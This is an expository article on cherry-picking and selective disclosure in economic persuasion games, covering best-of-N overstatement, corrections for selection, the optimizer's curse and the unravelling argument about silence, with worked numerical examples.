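# Cherry-picking by evaluated agents: how selective reporting distorts judgements of ability

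## The agent, the evaluator and the evidence

Cherry-picking is the practice of showing the most favourable results and leaving out the rest. A graphic designer who applies for a job may have thirty finished pieces and send the employer the three that look best. All three are genuine and good, but the employer wants to know how good the designer is. How much can the employer learn about the designer's ability from pieces picked in this way, and how wrong will the employer be if they forget about the other twenty-seven?

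Economists have worked on the question since around 1980, mostly with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) described "persuasion games", in which an interested party provides the data that somebody else uses to make a decision. His example was a salesman and a buyer. Defence lawyers choosing exhibits and newspapers choosing what to print are in much the same position as the salesman. Because the settings vary, papers in the field use many names for the two parties. Here the *agent* is the party being judged, who chooses what to show (elsewhere the sender, researcher or proposer), and the *evaluator* sees what the agent shows and acts on it (elsewhere the receiver or responder). *Ability*, written θ, is whatever the evaluator wants to find out, which in some models is the quality of a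 product or the effect of a drug.

### The order of events

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of Milgrom's model that fits the designer's situation well. The model has four steps.

1. The agent has some ability θ. The evaluator cannot see it and starts from a *prior*, a probability for each level that θ might take.
2. Chance produces N results. Each depends partly on θ and partly on luck, and the luck in one result has nothing to do with the luck in another.
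3. The agent looks at all N results and shows the evaluator at most K of them.
4. The evaluator looks at the results on show, revises the prior and takes an action, such as setting a grade or a salary.

The evaluator wants the action to match the agent's ability, θ. Farina and colleagues make the evaluator's loss the squared distance between the two, so the best action is the average value of θ given everything the evaluator knows. The agent wants the highest action possible, whatever θ is. A poor designer wants the job as much as a good one, so the evaluator can't infer anything about ability from the wish to impress.

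In Milgrom's version the agent knows only the N results, while in Farina and colleagues' version the agent also knows θ. They made this choice for their laboratory experiment, so that a larger N would give the agent more results to choose from without also teaching the agent more about θ.

The limit K needs justification, since the designer could in principle send all thirty pieces. Milgrom's reason was that a buyer can take in only so many observations. Farina and colleagues add that column space and airtime are limited, that college applications cap the number of recommendation letters, and that checking evidence takes resources, so a third party may be able to verify only a few items.

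The basic model also assumes that the evaluator knows both N and K. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption about N. They keep it so that any mistake an evaluator makes in their experiment must come from misjudging the selection, not from guessing badly how many results exist. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies an evaluator who cannot tell how much data the agent had.

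### Evidence the agent can withhold but not invent

Results in this model are *verifiable evidence*: the agent can withhold them but cannot invent or alter them. An agent whose three results are an A, a C and a D can show the A alone, the A and the C, or nothing, but not two As. In Milgrom's account, product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws hold a salesman to this rule. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives other reasons for the assumption, including that a third party can check claims and that the agent has a reputation to protect.

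Cherry-picking is possible when an agent can prove that each reported result is real but not that there are no others. The designer, for example, can show that the three pieces are the designer's own work, but can hardly show that a fourth, worse piece does not exist. In the first version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom describes as an extreme form of verification. Most later work drops this assumption. For instance, *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) assumes an agent who can credibly disclose the outcome of every experiment but cannot prove that the disclosure is complete.

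### What a single result is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if ability is high than if ability is low. Farina and colleagues used two levels of ability and four possible results, which they printed on balls in an urn:

| Result | Probability if ability is high | Probability if ability is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 4.5 |
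| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| D | 10% | 45% | 0.22 |

*Bayes' rule* turns such a ratio into a belief. In its odds form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If an evaluator starts at even odds that the agent's ability is high, seeing one randomly drawn A raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If the evaluator starts at odds of 1 to 9, the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 2, or 33%.

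The likelihood ratios in the last column of the table fall steadily from A to D. This is the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that the better a result is, the more probable it is from an abler agent relative to a less able one. Milgrom proved that one result is more favourable than another for every evaluator who is still uncertain about the agent's ability if and only if it has the higher likelihood ratio.

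The property that higher results are better news about the agent can fail. In an example of Milgrom's, a venture's profit is the manager's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus luck of either 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 can then come only from a lucky manager who made no effort, while a profit of 0.1 can come only from an effort of 0.1, so the higher profit is worse news about effort. Most of the theory of cherry-picking rules such cases out, because without the property an agent would not know which results to pick.

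### Equilibrium

The 82% above is correct for an A drawn at random. If the agent instead shows the best of ten results, the evaluator learns only that at least one of the ten was an A. That happens 99.7% of the time when ability is high and 65% of the time when it is low. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.5, and the probability of high ability drops from 82% to 60%. Bayes' rule still applies, but the evaluator has to use the probability that the agent would *show* this result, which depends on the agent's strategy.

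The agent's strategy in turn depends on how the evaluator will interpret each result, so the two strategies have to be worked out together. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which the agent does as well as possible given the evaluator's inferences, and those inferences are correct given what the agent does. Suppose the agent has ten results and can show only one. In equilibrium, the evaluator responds to an A with an action of 0.60 and to anything lower with an action below 0.01. An agent with an A therefore shows it, and given that behaviour, 0.60 is the correct response. If the evaluator responded to an A with 0.82 instead, the agent would behave the same way, so 0.82 would be too high.

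Two further conditions exclude strange cases. First, the evaluator's beliefs must fit the evidence even when the agent does something unexpected. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), this means that the evaluator rules out any state in which the agent could not have sent the message. Second, the evaluator must act sensibly after every report. Milgrom pointed out that without this second condition, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore the salesman, so the salesman has no reason to report anything useful and doesn't. He thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise information on principle.

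### Neighbouring practices

Fabrication is the easiest to distinguish from cherry-picking. A designer who submits someone else's work has broken the rule that evidence must be verifiable, and the theory has to model this differently. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) model disclosure and falsification separately, and in the second model falsifying lowers the sender's payoff. Cherry-picking also excludes claims that nobody can check, such as "I work well under pressure". Economists call these cheap talk, and the evaluator must decide whether to believe them at all.

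Concealment is much closer to cherry-picking, and researchers long gave it most of their attention. Farina and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing N, the number of results an agent has, with K, the number it has room to show. If N equals K, the agent can hide a result only by leaving a place empty. An agent with three results and three places might, for example, show one A and leave two blanks. The evaluator can see the blanks and become suspicious, which, according to the argument known as unravelling, pushes agents to reveal everything. If N is much larger than K, the agent can hide results without leaving a blank. In the table above, an agent of low ability draws an A only one time in ten, yet after thirty draws it will have at least three As 59% of the time. It can then fill a three-piece portfolio with As, leaving no gap to make the evaluator suspicious.

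Selection also happens when nobody is trying to impress the evaluator. If only the healthiest patients take up a new treatment, its results will look good for reasons unrelated to the treatment. An evaluator who knows the pattern can correct for it with the same arithmetic as before, but here no agent reacts to the correction.

Last, some agents deliberately perform below their ability, like a golfer who plays badly to get a generous handicap. They want the evaluator to take a low action instead of a high one, and they make their own results worse, whereas a cherry-picker only chooses which results to report.

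### Choosing before the results and choosing after them

The designer picks from finished work. An agent can also bias the evidence earlier, by choosing which task to attempt or where to run a trial, and then report the outcome in full. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares these two kinds of selection in a small model of a medical trial. A treatment has an effect of 0 or 1 in Milan and, independently, 0 or 1 in Copenhagen. A patient's health without treatment is also 0 or 1, so a treated patient scores 0, 1 or 2. The evaluator wants to know the average effect over both cities and sees one patient's score. Suppose that the effect in each city and each patient's untreated health are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

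A researcher who picks the city at random gets the top score of 2 in 25% of trials. This rises to 37.5% if the researcher learns the effect in one city beforehand and goes elsewhere when it is zero, and to about 44% if the researcher treats a patient in each city and reports the higher score. Choosing after seeing the scores produces more top scores because it selects for luck in the patients' health as well as for the treatment's effect.

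Picking the city weakens the evidence more than picking the report, even though the report is picked later. An evaluator who knows how the choice was made should infer from a top score an average effect of 0.75 if the choice was random, 0.71 if the researcher picked the report, and 0.67 if the researcher picked the city. When the researcher picked the city, there is a one-in-three chance that they did so because the treatment does not work in the other one.

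Choosing before the results are known can be much like choosing afterwards. An exam candidate who reads the questions and can foresee how each answer would turn out chooses with nearly as much knowledge as someone who has already written all the answers. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) treats the candidate's choice of questions and a biased researcher's choice of data as the same mathematical problem.

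### Bias and loss of information

Selection can harm an evaluator in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is *bias*, which affects an evaluator who makes a *face-value inference*, treating the results shown as if they were all the results or a random sample of them. In the designer example, with the probabilities in the table and even odds at the start, an employer who sees three As and takes them at face value multiplies the odds of high ability by 4.5 for each A and becomes 99% sure of it. An employer who knows that these are the best three of thirty results should be 63% sure.

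An evaluator who allows for selection removes the bias, at least on average. In Bayesian updating, the belief a person expects to hold after seeing evidence equals the belief they held before, which Kartik and colleagues call a fundamental property. This holds even when an interested party chooses the evidence, provided the evaluator knows how that party chooses.

An agent can steer an evaluator whose beliefs are right on average. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who may design an investigation freely but has to report its full outcome to a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best design incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows this, and the probability of guilt she assigns still averages 30%, the true rate,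 yet she convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent.

The second harm is *loss of information*, which affects even evaluators who make no mistakes. It lowers *informativeness*, or how closely the evaluator's action tracks true ability, which Farina and colleagues measure as the correlation between the two. They calculate a correlation of 0.48 for one random result from the table, 0.45 for the best of ten and 0.05 for the best of fifty.

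The two harms can differ greatly in size. When the agent chooses from ten results, a reader who takes an A at face value puts the chance of high ability at 82%, when the correct figure is 60%. A reader who corrects for the selection still learns almost as much as from a randomly drawn result, because an agent who cannot produce an A in ten attempts almost certainly has low ability. With fifty results, nearly every agent has an A to show, so even a reader who makes the correction learns little from seeing one.

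Loss of information can hurt the agent too. Suppose the evaluator of the medical trial approves a treatment only if its estimated average effect is at least 0.70. A top score gives an estimate of 0.75 if the city was chosen at random, but only 0.67 if the researcher may have picked it. In the second case the evaluator rejects every treatment, including those that work in both cities, so the researcher would be better off unable to choose the city.

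Neither harm is certain. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in an earlier draft of *Strategic Sample Selection*, found that an evaluator who strongly favours rejection at the outset can do better with selected results than with random ones, even without suspecting any selection. The inflated results lead the evaluator to approve more good treatments as well as more bad ones, and the gain from the good ones can outweigh the loss from the bad. The published version also shows that the highest results from a larger pool are more informative than the same number drawn at random if the luck in each result follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the evaluator allows for the selection. They are less informative if the luck is exponentially distributed, which makes very lucky results more common.

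## How far the best of many results overstates ability

Suppose that the agent can show only one result (K = 1) and picks the best of N. Write F(x) for the probability that a single result is no higher than some score x. The best of N results is no higher than x only if all N of them are, and if the luck in each result is independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(best of N ≤ x) = F(x)^N

If a single result has a 10% chance of beating a score x, then F(x) = 0.9. The best of ten results beats x 65% of the time, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35, and the best of fifty beats it 99.5% of the time. Solving F(x)^N = 1/2 gives the median of the best result, which is at the 93rd percentile of single results for N = 10 and between the 98th and 99th for N = 50. These percentiles are the same for any continuous distribution of luck, but how many points above average they lie depends on the distribution,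 especially its upper tail.

### Thin tails and thick tails

If luck is normally distributed, the expected value of the best of N results generally has no simple formula, but numerical integration can calculate it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to N = 200. On average, the best of ten results is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifty is 2.25 above it.

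Exponential luck allows an exact answer. Picture N light bulbs with exponentially distributed lifetimes that average 1. A bulb that is still burning has the same expected remaining life as a new one. With N bulbs burning, the first failure therefore comes after 1/N on average, the next after a further 1/(N−1), and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average of 1. The longest lifetime has the expected value

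1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

or 2.93 for ten bulbs and 4.50 for fifty. Subtracting the mean of 1 leaves an excess of 1.93 and 3.50. The standard deviation is also 1, so these figures are comparable with the normal ones. The table adds a distribution with a still thicker tail, a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³.

| N | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
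| 10 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

*Expected excess of the best of N over the mean, in standard deviations*

The normal column grows slowly because very high results quickly become rare. About one normal draw in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. Raising the best result by another standard deviation therefore means multiplying N by a much larger factor each time. Under exponential luck the factor is always about 2.7. Under the power law, doubling N raises the best result by about 25%, however large N is. With only two results the order of the columns is reversed, because a thick tail makes little difference until the agent has enough draws to reach it.

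*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof of an upper bound on the values in the normal column. Let σ be the standard deviation and δ any positive number. The exponential of δ times the largest draw cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of δ times each draw, and that sum averages N·exp(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2. Choosing δ to minimise this bound gives σ√(2 ln N). The bound is loose for small N (2.15 standard deviations at N = 10, against a true value of 1.54), but like the true excess, it grows only as the square root of the logarithm of N.

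### A worked example with grades

In Farina and colleagues' urns, a high-ability agent draws an A 45% of the time and a low-ability agent draws one 10% of the time. The evaluator initially considers high and low ability equally likely, then sees one A.

1. An agent of high ability has no A among N results with probability 0.55^N, and an agent of low ability with probability 0.90^N.
2. An agent who has an A shows it, so the probability of showing an A is 1 − 0.55^N if ability is high and 1 − 0.90^N if it is low.
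3. Dividing the first of these probabilities by the second gives the likelihood ratio r, and at even prior odds the probability of high ability is r/(1 + r).

| N | Shows an A if high | Shows an A if low | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Face-value probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 4.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 70% | 19% | 3.67 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 95% | 41% | 2.32 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
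| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 1.53 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The last column is constant because the face-value calculation, 4.5 divided by 5.5, does not contain N. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, people's guesses fell in between, averaging 0.64 after an A when N was 50.

An evaluator who forgets about selection also overrates an agent that reports a B, even more than one that reports an A. Taken at face value, a B implies a 0.56 probability that the agent has high ability. If the B is the best of ten results, that probability should be less than 0.01, because an agent of high ability almost always gets at least one A in ten.

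When agents report the best of ten results (N = 10), the face-value evaluator puts the probability of high ability at 0.77 on average, although only half of the agents have it. Weaker agents benefit more: moving from one result to the best of ten raises the average probability assigned to high ability from 0.39 to 0.72 for low-ability agents, and from 0.61 to 0.82 for high-ability agents.

### What the correction needs

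With numerical scores, the simplest correction is to subtract the expected excess. Suppose an agent reports a score of 80, the best of ten, and its scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten is expected to exceed the agent's true average by 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points, so the corrected estimate is 72.3. This estimate is right on average whatever the agent's ability, but an evaluator who has a prior for that ability should combine the two.

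The evaluator therefore has to know both N and the spread of the results, and an error about the spread can easily distort the estimate more. If N was really 50 rather than 10, the estimate should have been 68.8, which is 3.5 points lower. If the standard deviation was really 10 rather than 5, the estimate should have been 64.6, which is 7.7 points lower. The evaluator can't work out the spread from a single reported score and has to use other evidence, such as the results of similar agents.

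The effect of a wrong N is easiest to see with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose upper tail is close to exponential. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selecting the best of N results from this distribution keeps its shape and moves it up by exactly ln N, in units of the distribution's scale. An evaluator who assumes the wrong N is therefore off by the logarithm of the ratio between the true number and the assumed one. Mistaking 50 results for 10, or 500 for 100, gives an error of ln 5, or 1.61. With grades, the error hardly matters when both numbers are large, because no result can be better than an A. Mistaking 50 for 10 moves the answer from 0.50 to 0.60, but mistaking 500 for 50 hardly changes it.

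The evaluator also needs to know the selection rule, because the same grade and number of attempts can support very different conclusions. Suppose an agent made ten attempts and shows one A. If the result was chosen at random, the probability of high ability is 0.82. If the agent picked the best of the ten, it is 0.60. If the agent instead kept trying until it got an A, the first nine attempts all failed to produce one, which has a likelihood ratio of (0.55/0.90)^9, or about 0.012. Multiplying by 4.5 for the final A gives 0.053, so the probability of high ability is only 0.05.

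A wrong estimate of ability may do no harm when the decision is yes or no. Di Tillio and colleagues consider an initially undecided evaluator who treats the better of two results as if it had not been selected. If luck is symmetric, the extra approvals of bad agents exactly balance the extra approvals of good ones. This balance holds only for two results. With normally distributed luck and two ability levels one standard deviation apart, an evaluator who sees the best of ten results approves 67 percentage points more of the bad agents, and only 31 points more of the good ones, than one who sees a single unselected result.

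### Correlated results

So far the luck in each result has been independent. Ten essays marked by the same lenient examiner share some of their luck, which makes the overstatement smaller. Suppose that luck is normal and every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, zero or more. Each result's luck then splits into a shared part with weight √ρ and a separate part with weight √(1−ρ), a decomposition that *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses. The shared part is identical in all N results, so the agent cannot raise it by choosing among them. The expected excess shrinks to

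√(1−ρ) × (excess for independent results)

If ten results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the best is on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 if they were independent. That is about what four or five independent results would give. An evaluator who assumes independence therefore subtracts too much and underrates the agent by 0.45 standard deviations. If all ten grades are copies of a single draw, an A is worth its face value of 0.82, and lowering it to 0.60 is a mistake. Needing a smaller correction doesn't make the score more reliable, because it still includes the examiner's leniency.

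Negative correlation increases the expected excess. If two results always have equal and opposite luck, the better one has an expected excess of 0.80, compared with 0.56 if they are independent. The increase can only be small when N is large, because the σ√(2 ln N) ceiling holds for any pattern of correlation, and *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, points out that independent normal draws are asymptotically the worst case. The figure for independent results is therefore close to the largest correction an evaluator could justify without knowing how the results are correlated, at least if N is large.

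Picking the best of many results does not inflate a score measured after the choice. A student might practise ten topics, pick the one that went best and then sit a fresh exam on it. The practice score overstates the student's ability, but the exam score is right on average because the new luck in it averages zero.

### Comparing agents who both select

Often the evaluator only wants to know which of two agents is better. If both show the best of the same number of results, and luck has the same distribution for both, selection raises both scores by the same expected amount. The expected gap between the scores is then the true gap in ability. The weaker agent may still score higher by luck, as it could if the results were chosen at random.

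When two agents each show the best grade from the same number of results, they tie more often as that number grows. Suppose one agent has high ability and the other low. If each shows a single random result, the abler agent has the better grade 67% of the time, they tie 19% of the time, and the ranking is wrong 14% of the time. If each shows the best of ten, the ranking is wrong only about 0.2% of the time, but they tie 65% of the time. If each shows the best of fifty, both show an A 99.5% of the time, so the evaluator can hardly rank them.

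Ranking reversals become common when agents report the best of different numbers of results. If luck is normally distributed and the agents are equally able, the best of fifty results is on average 0.71 standard deviations higher than the best of ten, and 2.25 higher than a single result. Ranking agents by their reported scores is therefore wrong on average whenever the abler agent has fewer results and its lead in ability is smaller than this difference. Suppose one agent reports 80 as the best of ten and another reports 82 as the best of fifty, with a standard deviation of 5 for both. The corrected estimates are 72.3 and 70.8, so the agent with the lower score is probably better. A leaderboard that lets some entrants try more versions than others has the same problem.

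For Gumbel luck, the result of Di Tillio and colleagues leads to an exact formula. Measure ability in units of the distribution's scale and give the agents abilities θ₁ and θ₂ and numbers of results N₁ and N₂. Then

P(agent 1 shows the higher result) = N₁e^θ₁ / (N₁e^θ₁ + N₂e^θ₂)

Having five times as many results helps an agent as much as 1.61 more units of ability. An agent one unit more able than its rival shows the higher result 73% of the time when both have the same number of results, but 35% of the time when the rival has five times as many.

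The ranking can also reverse in the graded example. A B from an agent with only one result gives a 0.56 probability of high ability, while an A picked from fifty results gives 0.50, although the A looks far better at face value. Once an agent has sixteen or more results to pick from, its A is weaker evidence of high ability than a single random B.

A comparison at equal N can still be unfair if one agent's results vary more. Suppose two agents each report the best of ten results, and the standard deviation is 5 points for the steady agent and 10 for the erratic one. Selection adds 7.7 points to the steady agent's score and 15.4 to the erratic agent's. The erratic agent will look better on average unless the steady agent's mean score is at least 7.7 points higher.

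The evaluator adds a further selection by picking a winner. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that somebody who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When neighbouring options are 1 apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). When they are 3 apart, the evaluator picks the best one 98% of the time and the average excess falls to 0.07.

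The evaluator's selection adds to the agents' own. If three equally able agents each show the best of ten results and the evaluator picks the highest, the winning score is the best of thirty, since (F^10)^3 = F^30. If luck is normally distributed, that score lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above true ability, so an evaluator who subtracts 1.54 for the agents' selection still overrates the winner by 0.50. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods before comparing them. If the prior is right and the calculation allows for the number of results each agent chose from, the adjusted estimates already account for the chance that a high score was mostly luck, and choosing the highest requires no further correction.

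## Why silence can count against an agent, and when it does not

An agent with a poor result may prefer to show nothing, and the evaluator then has to decide how to interpret the silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in the same year, both concluded that under certain conditions the evaluator should assume the worst, so agents have no reason to hide anything.

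### The unravelling argument

Suppose each agent has a single score equal to its ability, so that luck plays no part. The score is a whole number from 1 to 5, and all five values are equally likely. The evaluator gives a silent agent the average score of all the agents that would stay silent.

If nobody showed a score, a silent agent would be rated 3. An agent with a 5 does better by showing it. Once those agents show their scores, silence can only come from agents with 4 or less, so a silent agent's rating falls to 2.5. That gives agents with a 4 even more reason to show theirs, and so on down.

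| Scores still silent | Assessment of a silent agent | Highest silent score, which gains by showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

An agent with a score of 1 is rated 1 whether or not it reports its score. The evaluator therefore learns every agent's score, including those of agents that stay silent.

These are steps in reasoning, and no time has to pass between them. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with a seller to reach the conclusion. In his example, a seller has a box of between zero and 100 apples, and may leave it unlabelled or make any true statement about it. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should expect an unlabelled box to be empty.

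Milgrom gives a shorter proof. Any agent can get its true score by showing it, so no agent ends up with less. If some agents ended up with more, the average assessment would exceed the average true score, which is impossible when the evaluator's beliefs are correct. So every agent gets exactly its true score.

Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose information as well as forbid them to lie. He thought it fairly obvious that, with free entry, good sellers would disclose to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He therefore studied the harder case of a monopolist with no repeat customers, and found that even this seller would disclose everything voluntarily. If his premises hold, the law needs to ban lying but does not need to require disclosure.

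The argument needs all of the following:

1. The evaluator knows that the agent holds the evidence.
2. The agent cannot fake it.
3. Showing it is free.
4. The agent can show all of it.
5. The agent always wants a higher assessment, and the evaluator knows this.
6. The evaluator is fully sceptical, and assumes the worst that fits whatever the agent has shown.

Small departures from the argument's assumptions can matter, because its last steps may rest on tiny gains. Suppose that only one agent in a thousand scores 1 and the other four scores are equally common. When only the 1s and 2s are still silent, the average score among silent agents is 1.996. An agent with a 2 then gains just 0.004 by speaking, so even a trivial burden would keep it silent.

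An agent with more results than it has room to show can leave out the bad ones without falling silent. The next section covers this case. The other premises fail in different ways.

### Claims nobody can check

If faking takes no effort, an agent with a 1 can produce a 5 as easily as an agent who earned it, so a 5 is not evidence of ability and everyone gets the average of 3. Grossman considers a similar case, in which claims about quality cost too much to communicate or verify. The best doctor in existence, for example, may have no affordable way to prove it to a patient. Good and bad sellers then receive the same price, which economists call the lemons problem.

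Grossman's solution is a warranty on an outcome that both sides can observe later. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. Good machines break 10% of the time and bad ones 50%. If the seller charges 100 and promises to refund it if the machine breaks, the buyer ends up equally well off with either kind. The seller keeps 90 on average if the machine is good and 50 if it is bad.

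Suppose a seller offers the machine for 88 with no warranty. The owner of a good machine would earn more with the warranty, so the offer must come from the owner of a bad one, and the buyer should refuse it. A missing warranty counts against the seller just as a missing score does. The remedy works only if the buyer cannot influence whether the machine breaks, which Grossman assumes.

### Mixed motives and trusting evaluators

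The evaluator reads silence as bad news because agents want to look good. If every agent wanted a *low* assessment, like the golfer who wants a generous handicap, the same reasoning would lead the evaluator to conclude that a silent agent is a 5.

The argument fails when the evaluator does not know whether the agent wants a high or a low assessment. Suppose half of the agents want a high one and half a low one, whatever their scores. In one equilibrium, the evaluator treats silence as a score of 3. Agents who want a high assessment reveal a 4 or a 5, those who want a low one reveal a 1 or a 2, and the remaining 60% say nothing. The evaluator then learns nothing from silence about whether the agent is above or below average.

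Too much trust has a similar effect, except that the errors all favour the agent. An evaluator who treats silence as uninformative gives silent agents a 3. Agents with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, and the evaluator overrates them by 1.5 on average. Farina and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people are too trusting of silence.

Trusting evaluators can also make agents harder for sceptical evaluators to judge. Suppose half of all evaluators give silence a 3, and agents cannot tell which kind they face. If agents with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, sceptics give silence a 1.5, so the average across all evaluators is 2.25 and an agent with a 2 is better off staying silent. The sceptics are right on average, but they cannot tell a 2 from a 1, as they could if all evaluators were sceptical.

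### When the agent may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to reveal, such as an earnings forecast whose release would move the share price but not change future earnings. One explanation, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

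*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing after a bad one, so a buyer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the result was bad or the test was inconclusive. An honest seller whose test was inconclusive cannot prove it, because there is no document to show. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, in *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, point out that accounting has the same asymmetry. A manager can report a past misstatement in the accounts but has no simple way to report that none occurred.

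Suppose an agent's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p the agent has a score that reveals its ability exactly, and otherwise it has no score. Whether it has a score is unrelated to its ability. Agents with scores above some threshold x show them, and agents with lower scores stay silent. We can find x in three steps.

1. Two groups are silent. Agents with no score make up a share 1 − p of all agents and have an average ability of 1/2. Agents hiding a low score make up a share px and have an average ability of x/2.
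2. The average ability of a silent agent is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px].
3. An agent whose score is exactly x must be indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so this average must equal x.

Multiplying out gives

p x² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

For p = 0.5, the solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Half of the agents have a score, and about 41% of them hide it.

Unravelling begins here too, but it soon stops. If the evaluator starts by valuing silence at 0.5, every agent with a score above 0.5 shows it. The average ability of those still silent is then 0.417, so agents with scores between 0.417 and 0.5 show them too, which lowers the average only to 0.414. It stays there because agents without scores have to remain silent, however low the evaluator values silence. If every agent had a score, the same steps would lower the value of silence from 0.5 to 0.25, then 0.125,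 and on towards zero.

| Chance that the agent has a score (p) | Threshold, and value of silence (x) | Share of all agents who are silent | Share of silent agents who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | none |

Even if the evaluator only slightly doubts that an agent has a score, a fair number of agents can hide poor scores. When the evaluator is 99% sure that the agent has a score, agents still withhold the worst 9% of scores.

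Agents with low scores gain from this. At p = 0.5, the scores they hide average 0.21, but the evaluator values these agents at 0.41. The worst agent gains the most, receiving 0.41 instead of 0. Agents with no score lose on average, because their average ability is 0.5 and the evaluator also values them at 0.41. The losses balance the gains because the evaluator is right on average. Agents who show their scores neither gain nor lose.

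An agent with no evidence to report would therefore like to prove that it has none. If it could, the evaluator would give it 0.5. The remaining silent agents would then all be withholding evidence, and because the evaluator could infer this, silence would no longer protect them.

The evaluator loses information when agents can choose whether to show their scores. At p = 0.5, informativeness, the correlation between assessment and ability, is 0.56, but it would be 0.71 if everyone with a score had to show it. Being more suspicious of silent agents would not help, because their average ability could not fall below 0.41 whatever threshold the agents used, a property theorists call the minimum principle. An evaluator who gave silent agents a zero would get everyone with a score to show it, but would badly underrate those without one.

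Bad news from another source can lead a silent agent to disclose its score. Suppose the evaluator learns that the agent's ability is below 0.6. At p = 0.5, the disclosure threshold falls in proportion, from 0.41 to 0.25. An agent that was hiding a score of 0.35 now shows it to prove that its ability is not even lower. Jung and Kwon observe that this kind of disclosure can reveal that a manager withheld information earlier.

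Blurring the scores can also make agents disclose more without making the evaluator better informed. Suppose p is 0.5 and a test reports every score between 0.3 and 0.6 only as "between 0.3 and 0.6". The evaluator rates an agent with that result at 0.45, the average for the range, and a silent agent at about 0.42. Agents in that range therefore show their results, and the share of agents with a score who hide it falls from 41% to 30%. But the evaluator can no longer tell a 0.3 from a 0.6, and the average squared error rises slightly, from 0.0572 to 0.0581. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that, in their version of the model, no blurred measurement does better than a precise one if doubt about whether the agent has evidence is the only obstacle.

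### When showing a result is costly

Verrecchia (1983) examined a manager who certainly has the information but for whom disclosing it is costly, for example because competitors could use it. Zhu's slides on the paper, titled *Verrecchia (1983)*, again describe a threshold above which the manager releases the news and below which he withholds it.

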